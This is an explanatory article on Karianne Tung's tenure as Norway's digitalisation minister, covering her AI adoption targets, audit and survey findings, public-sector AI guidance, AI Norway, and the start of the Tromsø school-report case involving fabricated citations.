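# Karianne Tung on AI in the Norwegian public sector and on responsible use

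## Who is Karianne Tung, and what could she decide about AI in government?

Karianne Oldernes Tung is a Norwegian Labour Party politician who served as minister of digitalisation and public governance from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026. From 1 January 2024 she headed the new Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (the Ministry of Digitalisation). She pressed public bodies to use artificial intelligence, aiming for 80 per cent of the public sector to do so by 2025 and all of it by 2030, and insisted that they use it safely and responsibly. But her power to make them act was limited, because most of them answered to other ministers or to elected local councils.

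### Career and departure

Tung comes from Stadsbygd in Trøndelag, in central Norway, and began in local politics. She sat on the municipal council in Rissa from 2003 to 2011, on the Sør-Trøndelag county council from 2007 to 2015 and on Trondheim's municipal council from 2019 to 2023, according to ABC Nyheter's *Fakta om Karianne Tung* (2026). In 2017 she became leader of the Labour Party in Sør-Trøndelag, and then the first leader of the merged party branch for all of Trøndelag. She has a bachelor's degree in political science from NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, and later worked there as a senior adviser.

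Tung was a member of the Storting, Norway's parliament, from 2013 to 2017. According to her official biography, regjeringen.no's *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*, she sat on the health committee until June 2015 and then on the transport and communications committee. She knew hospital policy from her committee work, although as minister she had very little say over hospitals. Her last job before joining the government was chief executive of Trondheim Tech Port, an interest organisation for technology in the city.

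Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced Tung's appointment and the new ministry on the same day. For the first two and a half months she worked inside the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, which then had two ministers. According to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023), three of its departments, with about 130 employees, then moved out to form her ministry. She had a wide field for a staff of that size, covering digital policy, public administration reform, the state's policy as an employer, the running of the county governors' offices and the construction of the new government buildings. Støre said at the time that she would "need to work closely with many other members of the Government".

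Tung left in a cabinet reshuffle on 11 September 2026. That morning, Tu.no's *Flere medier* (2026) relayed reports from Adresseavisen, Dagens Næringsliv, Aftenposten and the public broadcaster NRK that she had asked Støre to replace her, but noted that nobody had confirmed them. A few hours later, Støre told the press that she had stayed longer than the two of them had agreed at the start (Roaldseth and Grimnes, 2026, *Støre viste frem sine nye statsråder*). This suggests a planned departure, though it is the prime minister's account of his own reshuffle. Two weeks later, Henning Meese, editor-in-chief of Computerworld Norway, wrote in *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne* (2026) that it was not known whether she had wanted to go or Støre had wanted somebody else.

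Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, had been her state secretary (a minister's political deputy) in 2024 and 2025, before he moved to the same post at the Ministry of Finance. When she handed over the key, Tung said she was proud to have built "the digital foundation" (translated from Norwegian) for the country to build on, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*.

### Who decides what in Norwegian government

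Just before the reshuffle, the cabinet consisted of Støre and 19 ministers (Olsson and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Opplysninger til NRK*). Each minister heads a ministry and answers to parliament for it. Agencies under the ministries do most of the state's daily work, such as collecting taxes, paying benefits and processing residence permits, and each agency takes orders from its own ministry. The finance minister can therefore instruct the tax administration to start using an AI tool, while the digitalisation minister can only recommend it or try to persuade the finance minister.

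A ministry usually gives such orders in a *tildelingsbrev*, a yearly letter that sets out an agency's budget, goals and reporting requirements. On 6 February 2026, Tung's ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, sent one to its Digitalisation Agency (Digdir), which advises public bodies on digital matters. *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026) runs to more than twenty pages and contains four main priorities, numbered assignments with deadlines, and a budget of 1.32 billion kroner. The first priority is to create AI Norway, a national advice service on AI. Roughly 70 per cent of the budget goes to shared digital services such as electronic identification and Altinn, the portal where businesses and citizens file forms with the state. AI Norway gets 10 million kroner, less than one per cent.

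Tung could not write to other ministers' agencies in this way. Sikt, an agency that provides shared services to schools and universities, gets its AI expectations from the education ministry, Kunnskapsdepartementet, which measures it partly on whether it uses AI responsibly to become more efficient. The Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ) gets its letter from the finance ministry, Finansdepartementet, but in *Statsbudsjettet 2026* that ministry passes on the wishes of Tung's ministry along with its own.

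She could reach the whole of central government at once through the digitalisation circular, which applies to the ministries and the state's administrative bodies. Digdir's *Digitaliseringsrundskrivet* (2019), a version from before she took office, describes the circular as a compilation of orders and recommendations, and separates requirements, recommendations and guidance on every point. A new version came out on 9 February 2024, a few weeks after her ministry opened, according to UDI's *D-1/24 Digitaliseringsrundskrivet* (2024).

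How binding a point in the circular is depends on which of those categories it falls into, and the ministry chose the non-binding one for AI. According to *Tildelingsbrev 2026*, the circular recommends that public bodies have a plan for using AI to work more efficiently. In the same passage, the ministry orders the Digitalisation Agency to have such a plan, make sure its staff know the internal routines for AI, and account for the work in its annual report. This difference in treatment follows fairly directly from the division of powers, although the cabinet could still have agreed on a common requirement.

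Tung has even less control over Norway's 357 municipalities, which run schools, nursing homes, child welfare and primary health care under locally elected councils. A minister cannot instruct a municipality as she can an agency. The state steers municipalities through laws and grants, and when the government created Tung's ministry, it left municipal finances and local government administration with the minister of local government. Stortinget's *Tabelloversikt over statlige pålegg, krav og føringer rettet mot statlige virksomheter*, an overview for parliament, includes a 2021 requirement that state bodies planning digital measures that affect municipalities discuss them early with KS, the municipalities' association.

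The circular requires only state bodies to use certain shared digital services. In the 2026 letter, her ministry asked the Digitalisation Agency to examine whether that duty should cover the entire public sector, and whether that would require a law or regulation. KS was to take part in the work.

Shortly after Tung left office, Arild Haraldsen, a political scientist and long-time consultant on digitalisation, wrote that regional health authorities run the state's hospitals, with the health minister at the top. Haraldsen (2026), in *Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte*, added that purchases of health IT must follow the Patient Records Act and meet especially strict demands on privacy and security, because a mistake can harm a patient, while mistakes in other public systems mostly cause administrative trouble. He concluded that the digitalisation of health care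 largely runs without the digitalisation minister, even though he considered health care by far the largest sector and the one where digitalisation would do most for society.

### Strategy, money and law

Tung had three further means of influence across these boundaries. One was the Digitalisation strategy of September 2024, which set out the whole government's plan for the years to 2030, so she could hold other ministers to it, at least politically. Her ministry's formal task was to coordinate the follow-up, and the Digitalisation Agency collects reports on each measure's progress twice a year. This gives a minister an overview and a chance to complain, but no power to carry out another minister's measures.

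Funding gave her somewhat more influence. Public bodies can apply to the Digitalisation Agency's co-financing scheme for digital projects, which has 152.8 million kroner in 2026. State bodies that expect savings from a project accept future budget cuts in return for a grant, and the ministry asked for a list of all projects since 2016 with the cuts that applicants had promised. The sums for AI in the ministries themselves were small. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 1 2026* (2026) let the ministries' joint IT organisation spend up to 3 million kroner extra on it that year.

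Legislation applies to everyone, including municipalities, hospitals and private companies. Tung's main legislative task was the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems by level of risk and which Norway is to adopt through the European Economic Area. In Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), a supplementary letter to the Digitalisation Agency, the ministry planned to put a bill before parliament in spring 2026. A minister can draft a bill and argue for it, but only parliament can pass it, and Støre's government had no majority there.

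### Adviser, regulator and auditor

The Digitalisation Agency is mainly an adviser and service provider. It helps shape and carry out digital policy, coordinates projects that involve several public bodies, and runs the shared services that took up most of its budget. Its inspections check whether websites and apps are accessible to people with disabilities. It does not penalise public bodies that ignore its advice on AI.

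The Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) enforces the rules on personal data, which cover any AI system that processes information about identifiable people. It can fine a public body or order it to stop the processing. The authority is administratively under Tung's Ministry of Digitalisation, but it is independent, and she cannot tell it how to decide a case. She could therefore encourage a municipality to adopt an AI tool that the authority then forbids.

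The National Audit Office (Riksrevisjonen) works for parliament and is not part of the government. It checks the state's accounts and examines whether ministries and agencies achieve what parliament has decided. It reports its criticism to parliament, which may then call the minister to account. The Digitalisation Agency must send the Audit Office a copy of its annual report.

### Generative AI and hallucination

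Public bodies have used some kinds of AI for years, for instance to select tax returns for a closer look. Most office workers now use the word to mean generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. The text tools use a language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of writing to predict what is likely to come next in a text. The model writes an answer by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Further training makes the answers useful and polite.

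This basic procedure does not check the answer against the facts. A language model can therefore hallucinate, which means presenting false content, such as an invented source, as fact. It generates true and false sentences in the same way, and they look alike. Many products now search the web or the user's files before answering, which makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

In *Statsbudsjettet 2026* (2026), Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet noted that the Digitalisation Agency had made a first version of *Kunnskapsassistenten* ("the knowledge assistant"), an AI assistant for office work, and asked the agency to develop it further with DFØ. A caseworker with such an assistant might upload sixty replies to a public consultation on a new regulation, ask for a two-page summary of the objections, and get in a minute what would otherwise have taken her two days. The summary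 may be excellent, but it may also credit a municipality with an objection it never raised, or cite a section of an act that does not exist. She will probably catch such an error if she has read the replies, but probably not if she used the assistant to avoid reading them, and the error may then end up in the minister's papers.

### Two verdicts from September 2026

On the day Tung left, Mehammer (2026) reported in *Høye forventninger til arvtakeren* that the IT industry praised her efforts. Computerworld Norway then published two longer assessments, three days apart.

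Meese wrote on 25 September that there were good arguments for calling Tung the most visible and clearest minister ever to hold the role, though he found that only a handful of the ministers responsible for public digitalisation since Bendik Rugaas in 1996 had left much of a mark. He conceded that visibility is no measure of success in itself and that getting something done matters more. But he thought political debate about technology more or less requires a minister whose ambitions the public knows, and that Tung had argued well for the government's policy, whatever one thought of it.

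Haraldsen wrote on 28 September that Tung was never a good digitalisation minister. He agreed with Meese that she had been clear in public debate, but said she had not managed to remove the obstacles to digitalisation or give it any clear direction. He put part of the blame on the office, which he thought gives any minister little room to act.

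## Why did she want every public body to use AI, and did the targets make sense?

Tung argued that AI would help Norway cope with a shortage of workers by letting the public workforce get more done. The country will have more old people who need care but no more people of working age to look after them, and the state expects less money from oil. In a 2025 press release, she said new technology can free up time, improve services and "ensure that we can use our people where they are needed most" (translated from Norwegian), according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*. The year before, in Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsforum skal sette fart på digital og grønn omstilling*, she predicted that faster adoption would free up labour, create jobs and help solve major social problems.

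The government's digitalisation strategy of September 2024, *Fremtidens digitale Norge*, gives the same reasoning. In their joint foreword, Støre and Tung wrote that digitalisation is a tool Norway needs, not a goal in itself. The strategy also cites a Statistics Norway projection that the country will be short the equivalent of nearly 70,000 full-time health workers in 2040.

It is less obvious how AI in a government office relieves a nursing home. If a lawyer in a directorate saves an hour on a memo, she will most likely spend it on another memo. For that hour to benefit people who need care, her employer has to do without some of her time, and a municipality has to hire, train and pay a care worker. Tung controlled neither step. Her argument therefore required public bodies not only to use AI widely, but also to know how much time they had saved and be willing to give some of it up.

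### The targets

By mid-April 2024 Tung had announced that 80 per cent of the public sector was to use AI by 2025. She stated the goal in parliament on 8 May, according to the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The government's Digitalisation strategy then set targets of 80 per cent of public bodies in the course of 2025 and 100 per cent by 2030. This wording clarified that the first deadline was the end of 2025, which "by 2025" had left unclear.

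The list of main goals at the front of the strategy has a different aim for 2030, which is for all central government bodies to use AI, up from 43 per cent. That aim leaves out the municipalities, which make up most of Norway's public bodies.

The chapter on AI does not define "use". A directorate where one press officer drafts with ChatGPT could count as much as the Tax Administration, which has run its model for selecting tax returns since 2014. The target also counts organisations rather than people, so a tiny island municipality has the same weight in it as Oslo.

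### The National Audit Office's study

The government took its 43 per cent figure from the National Audit Office. The auditors wrote to around 200 bodies, nearly all state agencies and wholly state-owned companies outside defence. They then surveyed staff who worked with AI, gathered information on almost 200 systems and examined four in depth, at the Tax Administration, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olavs Hospital. The study covers 2018 to 2023, nearly all of it before Tung took office.

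The auditors used a broad definition of AI from the government's 2020 AI strategy. It covers systems that act on an interpretation of data to reach a given goal, including simple software robots. More than half of the reported systems used only simple models. But the auditors counted ChatGPT and similar products only where a body had adapted them or built them into its own system. A robot that moved figures between two accounting systems could therefore count as AI, but ordinary ChatGPT did not, even if everyone in an office used it to write letters.

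Even so, more than half of the bodies had no experience with AI, and fewer than one in five of these planned to start using it. Of the bodies with experience, 56 per cent had tried only one to three projects. The hospitals had the most systems and the most advanced ones. The auditors found few cases in which AI had made the public sector much more productive.

Legal and data problems caused much of the trouble. Around 40 per cent of the survey's respondents found it difficult to protect privacy when developing AI, and about half had struggled with poor or missing data. The Labour and Welfare Administration (Nav) still lacked a clear legal basis for processing personal data to develop AI, although the Data Protection Authority had raised the matter in January 2022.

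The auditors directed their main criticism at the Ministry of Digitalisation, which had no overview of AI use in central government and had never systematically evaluated the 51 measures in the 2020 strategy. A working group of ministries had existed since 2018 but had mostly exchanged information. The ministry pointed out that each sector is responsible for its own use of AI. The National Audit Office of Norway replied that this could not be left to the individual sectors, and called the ministry's efforts "unsatisfactory", the mildest of its three grades of criticism. The missing overview is a particular problem for the target, because Tung had set a percentage for AI use that her own ministry did not measure.

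Tung's formal answer, dated 7 August 2024, is an appendix to the Norwegian edition, Riksrevisjonen's *Kunstig intelligens*. She did not contest the criticism and agreed that the public sector had to make better use of AI. But she noted that the study ended in 2023 and that the government had created her ministry because it saw many of the same weaknesses. She also conceded that dividing responsibility between ministries can hinder digitalisation, since sectors often share the same problems.

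She promised shared computing power, language models for Norwegian and Sámi, better guidance, and quick follow-up on a proposed law on data sharing. She also cited a billion kroner for AI research over five years. She defended the 80 per cent target by saying that AI is the tool Norway needs for better, safer and simpler services, but did not explain how anyone would measure it. The auditors had no further remarks.

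### Did Norway reach 80 per cent?

The best-known figures come from the employer survey of HR leaders in central government bodies. The share of bodies that reported using AI rose from 34 per cent in autumn 2023 to 70 per cent in spring 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. The ministry named job advertisements, casework, service development, analysis and translation as typical uses.

On a separate question about personnel work alone, the share of bodies using AI rose from 19 to 41 per cent in a year, according to Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*. The later round included 122 HR leaders. These figures should not be compared with the 34 and 70 per cent, since a body may use AI in casework but not in recruitment. Comparing the 70 per cent with the strategy's starting point of 43 is equally misleading, because the auditors had left out most of the everyday chatbot use that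 spread afterwards.

The employer survey does not cover municipalities. The best source on them is *Bruk av kunstig intelligens (KI) i norsk offentlig sektor* (Krogstie, 2025), which builds on *IT i praksis*, a yearly survey by the consultancy Rambøll. Rambøll sent it to 503 public bodies and got 273 replies, 188 of them from municipalities. The respondents, mostly heads of IT, rated the degree to which their organisation had started using AI, on a scale from "to a very small degree" to "to a very large degree".

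If everyone who answered at least "to a small degree" counts as a user, central government was close to 100 per cent in 2025 and the municipalities close to 80. John Krogstie, a professor at NTNU, thinks "to some degree" comes nearer to real use. Other answers in the same survey give a more sober picture of how far the bodies had come and what they had got out of it:

| Per cent of bodies, 2025 | Central government | Municipal |
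|---|---|---|
| Early phase: exploring and planning | 50 | 76 |
| Developing or buying | 20 | 21 |
| Implementing | 26 | 2 |
| In regular operation | 3 | 0.6 |
| Better quality, at least to some degree | 56 | 59 |
| Faster work, at least to some degree | 65 | 60 |
| Time freed for other tasks, at least to some degree | 62 | 42 |
| Lower costs, at least to some degree | 26 | 21 |
| Fewer staff, at least to some degree | 6 | 6 |

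Whether Norway met the target depends almost entirely on what counts as use. On the loosest definition it probably did. Krogstie concluded the same, but added that it is unclear what this means in practice. If a body has to be implementing AI or running it in regular operation, only about 9 per cent qualified. The strategy sets no threshold, so either definition is defensible. Rambøll presented its results in September 2025, more than three months before the deadline, and nearly half of the bodies had not replied. Those that had done little with AI may have been less inclined to answer.

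Krogstie suspects that the 80 per cent target was meant to make AI look normal, so that a public body without it would seem the exception. This is a reasonable use of a target, and reported use in central government did double. But ChatGPT became available to everyone in late 2022, and Microsoft added Copilot to its office programs soon after, so use would have risen considerably even if no minister had asked for it.

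### What civil servants used it for

In June 2025 Tung's ministry received *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025), a closer study of generative AI in central government by Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau. The consultants combined the employer survey with a survey of state employees and examined ten bodies in depth. Of the HR leaders, 71 per cent reported that their organisation had started using generative AI, but only two in ten employees used it to some or a large extent.

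Those who used AI mostly worked with text. They drafted, simplified and summarised documents, looked for ideas, and retrieved information from internal files. A few bodies were trying more specialised tasks, such as analysing replies to public consultations or deciding whether a document belongs in the public record. Most were still exploring or running small pilots, and only a handful had built AI into their own systems.

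Employees reported that they saved time on routine work, and some thought the quality had improved. Tung's argument depends on turning these gains into higher productivity or lower spending for the organisation as a whole, but few bodies had considered how to do this. Many of Krogstie's respondents also reported faster work, but only 6 per cent reported fewer staff. That need not be a failure if the staff moved to more useful tasks, but somebody would have to check whether they did.

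Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau found several reasons why use remained low. Many employers had limited the tools to test groups, and internal guidelines restricted use at others. Where nobody had connected the tool to a particular task, employees had to work out for themselves how to use it. Staff wanted training, and several bodies were unsure what was legal and ethically defensible. Some interviewees worried that managers would use AI to monitor them, or that colleagues would talk less to each other.

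The consultants' first recommendation to employers was to be clear about which gains they want from AI. Employers still needed this advice more than a year after Tung had announced the target. In Krogstie's material from the same year, the most common barrier was high investment costs, reported by 56 per cent of bodies, followed by legal difficulties, reported by 51 per cent. More than a third also reported too little guidance from central authorities.

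### The 155,000 full-time equivalents

In November 2023, the consultancy Menon Economics estimated in *KI* (Svalheim, Skjeldrum and colleagues, 2023) that AI could save the public sector work equal to 155,000 full-time jobs a year if public bodies used it fully.

Menon began with an American database that divides 923 occupations into about twenty tasks each. It then used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, to sort the tasks into three groups: those where a language model could at least halve the time needed with equally good results, those where it could do so only with extra software or the ability to read images, and those where it would make little difference. Menon ran the sorting five times and kept the most pessimistic answer for each task, because GPT-4's answers tended to overstate its abilities.

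A task that the model could speed up directly counted in full, and one that required extra tools counted half. Menon then assumed an average saving of 60 per cent on these tasks. Leaving aside that core tasks weighed double, the formula is:

time saved = 0.6 × (direct tasks + 0.5 × tasks with extra tools) ÷ all tasks

If an occupation has twenty tasks, and AI speeds up four directly and six with extra tools, the estimated saving is 0.6 × (4 + 3) ÷ 20, or 21 per cent, because the six tasks count half. If 10,000 Norwegians have that occupation, the saving is 2,100 full-time equivalents. Menon did this calculation for every occupation in public administration and defence, education, and health and social services. The total saving was nearly 18 per cent of everyone employed in those sectors, including some people in private clinics and other private services.

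The calculation rests on American job descriptions, GPT-4's assessment of what a language model can do, and the assumption that every core task in an occupation takes equally long. It used no measurements of how long Norwegian caseworkers spend on their tasks. The total also consists largely of fractions of jobs. Caseworkers account for 22,000 of the full-time equivalents, but teachers, kindergarten assistants and health workers are high on the list too. A teacher who spends less time on messages to parents still has to be in the classroom, so the time she saves will seldom free up a post.

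Svalheim and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the figures uncertain, saw little reason to believe that employers would introduce AI everywhere it could help, and did not try to predict whether the gain would come as more output or more leisure. They could also point to experiments in which AI saved people time. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent. In another, consultants worked faster and better with AI, but became less likely to solve a task correctly when it was beyond the model's abilities. The estimate is also not necessarily too high, because the instructions given to GPT-4 described a model that could take in only about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. Newer products no longer have those limits.

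As others repeated the number, they left out its caveats. The National Audit Office of Norway used it in 2024 to illustrate the potential of AI. *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (Haraldsen, 2026) recounts that three researchers later objected in the news outlet Altinget that Norwegian AI policy should not be based on uncritical use of numbers made by AI. Haraldsen himself writes that Menon found 155,000 superfluous full-time equivalents, which is a stronger claim than Menon made.

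On 29 October 2025 the auditors published an updated version of their report, with a footnote explaining that the estimate came from GPT-4 and employment statistics and would be imprecise. They kept the main text's claim that the public sector "will be able to" make the saving if it uses AI fully. Tung left the figure out of her reply to the auditors, although it would have supported her case, and the strategy's chapter on AI does not include it either.

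### Problems before solutions

Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, criticised the target as soon as it was announced. According to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024), she told NRK that it was so unrealistic she almost had to laugh. She thought finding the problems had to come before offering solutions, and called for funding, skills and political goals.

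Reutter's remark has proved a poor forecast of how many bodies would report some use of AI, because chatbots turned out to be cheap and easy to try. Her objection about the order of things has held up much better, since many bodies had the tools in 2025 without having decided what to use them for. Tung's promises to the auditors met some of Reutter's demands, at least on skills and research money, but Tung did not give way on the target itself. In Digi.no's report on the employer survey, she said the goal was for everyone to use AI by 2030, and that she was pleased so many already did because it contributed to better, simpler and faster services. This assumes that use leads to better services, which is what her critics wanted evidence of.

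After she left office, Haraldsen wrote that nobody can meaningfully measure the 80 per cent target, that it counts activity instead of results, and that it makes AI an end in itself. The first criticism is a little too strong, since a clear threshold would have made the target measurable. The second is hard to rebut. A target for results might have covered the waiting time for a residence permit, or the share of decisions that an appeal body overturns, and each agency could then have decided whether AI was the best way to meet it. The auditors also held that each agency must judge for itself whether AI suits its work, but a target of 100 per cent leaves no room to conclude that it doesn't.

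Haraldsen also cites Inga Strümke, an AI researcher, who wrote that most organisations do not measure their gains from AI and that those that do find gains of around zero. He adds that rising licence costs are seldom counted. Without measurements, Tung could not show that the time had gone where she wanted it. This does not prove that there were no gains, and most public bodies had used generative AI for only a year or two.

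Towards the end she moved some way towards her critics. According to Haraldsen, she said that the work on AI now had to move from experiments to systematic use. This is a more demanding goal than her original one, particularly for the municipalities. In Krogstie's survey, municipalities spent 13 per cent of their IT working time on developing new functions, against 29 per cent in central government. Haraldsen calls them the Achilles heel of the government's AI strategy, because few have Oslo's resources and many are so short of money that they are tempted to use AI to save, with unfortunate results in cases such as Tromsø's report on its schools.

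## What did she mean by responsible use, and what help did public bodies get?

To Tung, responsible use roughly meant keeping AI under human control and respecting the law and the rights of the people it affects. She left the practical side to the Digitalisation Agency, which had begun drafting advice on generative AI before she became minister. In June 2026 she launched AI Norway for organisations that needed more help. Before that launch, officials in Tromsø had used ChatGPT to write a report on closing schools, and the report cited research that did not exist.

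### Seven principles

In their foreword to the Digitalisation strategy, Støre and Tung wrote that technology should not steer society and that "We shall steer the technology" (translated from Norwegian). They saw this control as a condition for people to trust the technology. They did not explain who "we" were. It could be parliament, an agency or a single caseworker, which have very different means of steering technology.

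The strategy's chapter on AI is somewhat more precise. In it, Regjeringen (the government) kept seven ethical principles from the national AI strategy of 2020. AI should respect human self-determination and control, be secure and technically robust, protect privacy, be transparent, promote inclusion and equal treatment, and benefit society and the environment. The seventh is accountability, which means that somebody has to answer for an AI system and its results, and auditors must be able to examine it.

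The government conceded that such principles can seem remote and may be hard for a single organisation to put into practice. Transparency, for instance, could mean that a caseworker must tell an applicant that ChatGPT helped with the letter, or only that she must be able to explain the decision. The government promised better guidance from the Digitalisation Agency and a requirement, in the digitalisation circular, that all state bodies follow the principles when they adopt AI. The requirement would not apply to municipalities, although the adoption targets included them.

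In the same chapter, the government wrote that public bodies and companies must dare to test AI and adopt it quickly, which takes leadership and a willingness to take risks. The two passages give department heads little guidance on when to go ahead and when to wait.

The principles also predate ChatGPT. A few weeks after Tung left, Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the government would rewrite the 2020 strategy. Tung's successor explained that the technology was very powerful and moving very fast, which had been true for most of Tung's time in office.

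### The guidance on generative AI

The Digitalisation Agency began its more practical work on 6 June 2023, four months before Tung's appointment. That day Jens Andresen Osberg, a lawyer and technologist at the agency, posted draft advice, *Spesifikke retningslinjer for bruk av generativ kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor* (2023), on the agency's online forum and asked readers to suggest changes. He called the guidance an "open beta". In a slide presentation, *Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor*, he explained that concrete advice depended on readers' input and that some of it would have to change quickly.

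The draft begins with the employer's responsibilities. Before a public body adopts generative AI, it must assess the risks of misuse, false information and data leaks, and the effect on the organisation. It should also train its staff. If citizens will communicate with the tool directly, the body should assess the law and the risks with particular care, always run a pilot first, and make sure people understand that they are dealing with AI.

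The strictest rule for employees is that they must not enter personal data, confidential or classified information, copyrighted material or security-sensitive information in a prompt, the instruction a user gives the tool. Osberg advised them to assume that the company behind the tool would receive the text, store it and use it to train its models, although the company's terms might give a more exact answer. He made an exception for bodies with a sufficient legal basis to process the information this way. A caseworker could therefore ask ChatGPT to simplify her agency's standard rejection letter, but not a letter containing an applicant's name and diagnosis. Deleting the name might not be enough, since the remaining details can identify somebody in a small municipality.

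For text, Osberg thought language models were particularly good at shortening, summarising and simplifying something the employee already had. He urged great caution in using them to look things up, because they had learned the structure of language and the facts they had picked up on the way were "a bonus" (translated from Norwegian). Their answers might also reflect their developers' values, which are not necessarily those of Norwegian society. The employee should check for plagiarism, with software if necessary, and always read and quality-check the result. As the sender, she has to stand by the content and cannot blame the tool afterwards.

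The advice on images is mostly about copyright. Written prompts are rarely a problem, but somebody usually owns an uploaded picture, so the user needs the right both to send it to the company's servers and to alter it. Osberg considered the rights to the finished image uncertain because major lawsuits were under way. The advice is also that public bodies should tell viewers that AI made the picture, especially if it looks realistic, and add a text description for people who cannot see it.

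Programmers face a different risk, because an assistant built into their editing program may read everything they write, while ChatGPT gets only what they paste in. They must keep access keys and other security information away from the built-in assistant. They should also tell the colleague who reviews the code that AI helped write it and which model they used. Osberg cited research from Stanford in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but trusted that code more. Those who used the assistant critically produced code with fewer weaknesses.

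The draft calls for openness about AI-generated images and code but has no similar rule for text, which is what most civil servants use AI for. A public employee asked on the forum whether her workplace should label such text. The agency apologised for taking far too long to reply and wrote that it knew of no general guidelines. It added that a label may not follow the text when others reuse it. That is a fair point about the open internet, but it is less of a problem inside a town hall, where a report usually passes through a few known people before it reaches the politicians.

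Another reader wanted the guidance to protect employees too, because an AI tool can record how they log in, how much they use it and what they write. Osberg replied that citizens' rights came first, and that he was unsure whether the problem was specific to generative AI.

The agency later moved the advice to its own website, still as an open beta. Parts of the first draft are out of date. It refers to Bing Chat and Google Bard, which have since been renamed, and warns that several models have no information about events after their training, though many products can now search the web. The advice to check the answer still applies. The agency now publishes step-by-step guides for public employees on AI Norway's website.

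### AI Norway

Tung launched AI Norway on 12 June 2026 with its director, Hans Christian Holte, a former head of the Labour and Welfare Administration. In a press release quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, she said it was meant to make it easier to get started for organisations that want to use AI but "don't know where to start" (translated from Norwegian). It was also meant for those that were unsure whether they were allowed to use AI or could not afford consultants.

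This diagnosis was reasonable, since many of Krogstie's respondents had reported legal difficulties and too little central guidance the year before. People at the agency had also noticed the gap between plans and practice. In a Digdir recording with an AI-generated transcript, Ellen Strålberg remarked that the public sector had not come very far with AI, especially in light of the "somewhat hefty" targets (translated from Norwegian).

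AI Norway (KI Norge) is part of the Digitalisation Agency and serves both public and private organisations, according to Kragh (2026) in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*. Its website is mainly for staff and decision-makers in the public sector. KI Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector* lists guides, articles on policy, ethics and regulation, documented examples from public bodies, and a sandbox for exploring AI tools. It also explains why language models should use the site as a source, presumably so that civil servants who ask a chatbot about the rules will get the agency's answer.

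The agency has also planned a regulatory sandbox under the EU AI Act, where organisations can develop and test a system with guidance from the authorities. Alexandra Schultz, a lawyer at the agency, said in *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen* that participants can avoid some fines and use the results when they seek certification. They may also use personal data to develop certain systems for purposes such as public health or better public services. The agency was to work with the Data Protection Authority and the communications authority, Nkom. A sandbox could be more useful than another guide to a municipality that does not know whether its idea is legal, although it can take only a few projects at a time.

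Tung left three months after the launch, too early for anybody to judge the results. The government has since proposed 45.1 million kroner for AI Norway in 2027, including an extra 30 million for AI safety. The money is meant to let AI Norway evaluate models and advise on their risks and on which models suit which purposes. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Lasse Ruud (2026), chief executive of the company PowerAI, found it easier to see what the money would go to than what would improve. He notes that Holte himself describes AI Norway as a small organisation.

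Ruud's example is a municipality that wants AI to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes misses an exception in the local rules, while another is more cautious and passes more questions on to a caseworker. The manager of the telephone queue may prefer the first model, and the person who corrects the mistakes may prefer the second. If AI Norway recommends one of them, Ruud thinks the municipality should at least be able to see how AI Norway reached that conclusion. He would also like AI Norway to test systems that many municipalities are considering, so that one thorough study could make nineteen others unnecessary.

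Ruud asks whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided against a system on Holte's advice. The question also applies to Tung, whose target of 100 per cent did not allow for such a decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds binding duties, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a welfare benefit or a school place. A public body that uses such a system must have competent people oversee it, keep its logs, register its use in an EU database and assess beforehand how it will affect fundamental rights. Citizens who write to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a chatbot. The Norwegian government expected most AI systems in use in 2024 to fall outside the regulation, so ordinary office use of Copilot will mainly be subject to older laws on privacy and administration. The new duties will bind Norwegian bodies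 only after parliament passes the law that the ministry planned to propose in spring 2026.

### Tromsø

In late 2024 Tromsø, the largest city in northern Norway, had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid state control of its finances. On 18 February 2025 the municipality presented a report that proposed closing eight schools. The best source on what followed is *Skolen min*, by Giske, Skog and colleagues, the local newspaper iTromsø's account of its own investigation. It is detailed and gives dates, but the newspaper wrote it to present its work to SKUP, a foundation for investigative journalism, so it emphasizes the newspaper's scoops.

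The municipality held nine public meetings, where many parents and school employees found the facts weak and the analysis thin. In late March, teacher education staff at the University of Tromsø contacted the press because they could not find several of the works in the list of sources. Reporters searched the web, university archives, library services and the national register of research. They also called researchers the municipality had cited, who told them that the references and quotations did not exist. iTromsø published the story on 27 March.

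Over the next ten days, the newspaper also reported a hundred miscalculations in the school documents and several pages copied from old research. On 6 April it reported that somebody had warned about errors in the sources two months before the report became public.

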